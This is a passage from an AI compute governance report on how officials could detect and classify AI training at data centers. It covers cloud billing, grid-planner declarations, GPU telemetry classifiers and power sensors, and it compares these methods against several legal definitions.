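A cloud provider knows more because it bills its customers for the chips they rent. Training a recent leading model on H100s takes about 70 million chip-hours. A customer who uses that much in a year, on thousands of chips with fast links between them, is almost certainly doing very large-scale AI work. The provider can't tell from the bill whether the customer is training one model or serving millions of users, and the bill doesn't include chips the customer rents elsewhere.

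Some researchers want cloud providers to keep records and verify compliance with AI rules. Chip-hours are less sensitive than a customer's data or models, but they would still reveal a project's size to competitors. Providers could limit the exposure by reporting only customers above a threshold.

Grid planners have also begun to ask for declarations of use. In May 2026, NERC sent utilities and grid operators an alert titled *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026). It advises planners to ask each computing site whether it is for AI training, inference, cryptocurrency mining or traditional computing, with percentages if it has several uses. Converting a cryptocurrency mine to AI training would trigger a new study of the local grid. The alert also calls for fault recorders at computing sites, which could capture fast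 power swings.

The advice isn't mandatory, and an owner's declaration doesn't prove how a site is used. Still, declarations can contradict each other, as when an owner tells the grid planner that a site is for ordinary storage and tells the tax office that it is for AI training. NERC's *Assessment of Gaps in Existing Practices, Requirements, and Reliability Standards* (2026) goes further and recommends that policymakers review the requirements for large customers to supply operating data.

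### Identifying the workload from inside

Researchers have tried to identify what a chip is doing without reading the customer's code or data. In *The MIT Supercloud Dataset*, Samsi, Weiss and colleagues (2021) published detailed logs from a university supercomputer, including processor, memory and file use for each job. They hoped others would use the logs to improve scheduling, predict failures and spot violations of the machine's rules.

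In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) used 3,430 labeled jobs from this collection to test whether a classifier could identify which of 26 types of neural network was running. They gave it 60 seconds of readings from each GPU, such as power, temperature and memory use. The best accuracy was 93%, with readings from the middle of a job. Readings from the first minute gave at most 83%, perhaps because many jobs begin with similar steps to load their data. Every job in the test was AI, so the result doesn't show that the method can separate AI from other work.

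Two studies did include other work. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used counters that NVIDIA builds into its GPUs, such as power, temperature and memory use, and read them once a second. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) instead used a sensor clamped around the power cable of one GPU and took ten million readings a second. The table compares these experiments with the simulated meter.

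| Study | Sample | What it distinguishes | Result | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | 3,430 jobs | 26 types of neural network | Up to 93% correct | One university machine; AI jobs only |
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on 9 GPU models | Training from everything else | 98.2% correct | Up to 8 GPUs at a time |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 930 five-second recordings | Training, inference and non-AI work | 97% correct | One H200; AI models the classifier had not seen before |
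| Kimpson and colleagues | 200 simulated recordings of each kind of site | One large training run from inference | At least 96% of runs detected | Simulation only |

Only Gargiulo and Kulp's experiment directly tests whether AI can be told apart from other work. Their classifier first sorts AI from other workloads, then training from inference. They recorded 17 language models and 25 other workloads, one of which was an idle GPU. This is a promising start, but a real cloud runs thousands of different programs, and a sensor on a GPU misses any AI that runs on CPUs.

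**Training or inference.** The evidence here is stronger. Rahman and Tajdari's runs included scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining and rendering, and their classifier caught 98.9% of training. It also wrongly flagged 3.1% of other work, which matters when training is rare. If 100 of a cloud's 10,000 GPUs were training models, the classifier would flag about 99 of them, along with about 300 others, so officials would have to treat a flag as a reason to ask questions. The classifier also needs examples from similar hardware. A version built only on data from consumer graphics cards often did worse than a coin toss on data center GPUs.

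Gargiulo and Kulp found that training stands out from inference mainly when the chip updates the model's parameters, a step that inference lacks. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference may become too similar for regulators to rely on the distinction.

No sensor on a single GPU can show whether a data center is running one large job or many small ones, because a chip in a run of 100,000 may behave much like a chip in a run of eight. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests looking at the number of accelerators, whether they run steadily near full speed, and the pattern of communication among them. An operator's job scheduler, the program that assigns work to machines, usually records which chips each job uses. If officials don't trust that record, the most direct alternative is a fast power meter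 for the whole site, because only a large synchronized job changes much of the site's power draw at once.

### Comparing the methods

A method's reliability depends on whom the officials suspect. A cloud provider checking a customer can trust its own GPU counters because the customer doesn't control the underlying machine. But if a regulator suspects the provider, the counters are not trustworthy evidence, since the provider could falsify the readings through the software that reports them. Rahman and Tajdari assume in their results that secure hardware would prevent this.

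An inspector's own sensor avoids that problem but needs physical access, probably with continuous supervision. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses the same kind of sensor to check an operator's declaration, which is closer to what an inspector would do. Putting sensors on a sample of machines is practical, but putting them on every GPU on a large campus would be very expensive. Operators also have good reason to restrict who keeps the recordings, for privacy. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical signals to recover the design and even the parameters of AI models.

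| Method | Cost to officials | Access needed | What it may expose | If the operator doesn't cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and permits | Low | None | Little that isn't already public | Works for large sites; says little about use |
| Purchase, lease and cloud records | Low to moderate | Legal power to demand documents | Customers and project sizes | Depends on honest third parties |
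| Fast meter for the whole site | Moderate | The grid connection | Timing of large jobs | Hard to falsify, but smoothing weakens the signal |
| GPU counters | Low per chip | The operator's software | Activity of each chip | Weak without secure hardware |
| Sensors on GPU power cables | High | Inside the servers | Possibly details of the models | Readings are independent, if officials can protect the sensors |

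The costs in the table are rough judgments, because nobody has run these methods as a national inspection program. Across the studies, classifiers make more mistakes when an operator deliberately disguises the work, sometimes many more, so officials should expect results no better than those from cooperative tests. The disguises usually slowed training or made it less efficient, so monitoring can hinder cheating even if it doesn't catch every case.

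### Which definitions the evidence can support

To apply rules based on size, officials need only a utility meter and an electricity contract. Satellite images can help them find sites that haven't registered, but power estimates from those images may be wrong by a factor of 1.4, so officials can't use them to determine whether a site near 50 MW is above or below that threshold.

An inspector can apply the physical test in S. 4214 by reading electrical drawings and walking through the halls. For South Korea's measure of AI equipment power, an inspector could check meter readings from the accelerator racks against purchase invoices. This would catch most exaggerated claims without revealing what the customers compute.

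To apply a definition based on chips, an inspector needs invoices, shipping records and serial numbers. For the US remote-access rule, the inspector also needs cloud contracts and ownership records, because a GPU's power draw is the same no matter who owns the company renting it.

Definitions based on use are the hardest to check. GPU counters could help a cooperative operator show how many hours its chips spent on training, but they could not determine whether S. 5054's 20% test is met, because the bill doesn't specify what to measure. None of these sensors can establish a model's purpose either. A training run for a military intelligence agency can look exactly like one for a chatbot company, so an export official has to rely on contracts, correspondence and people who know about the project.
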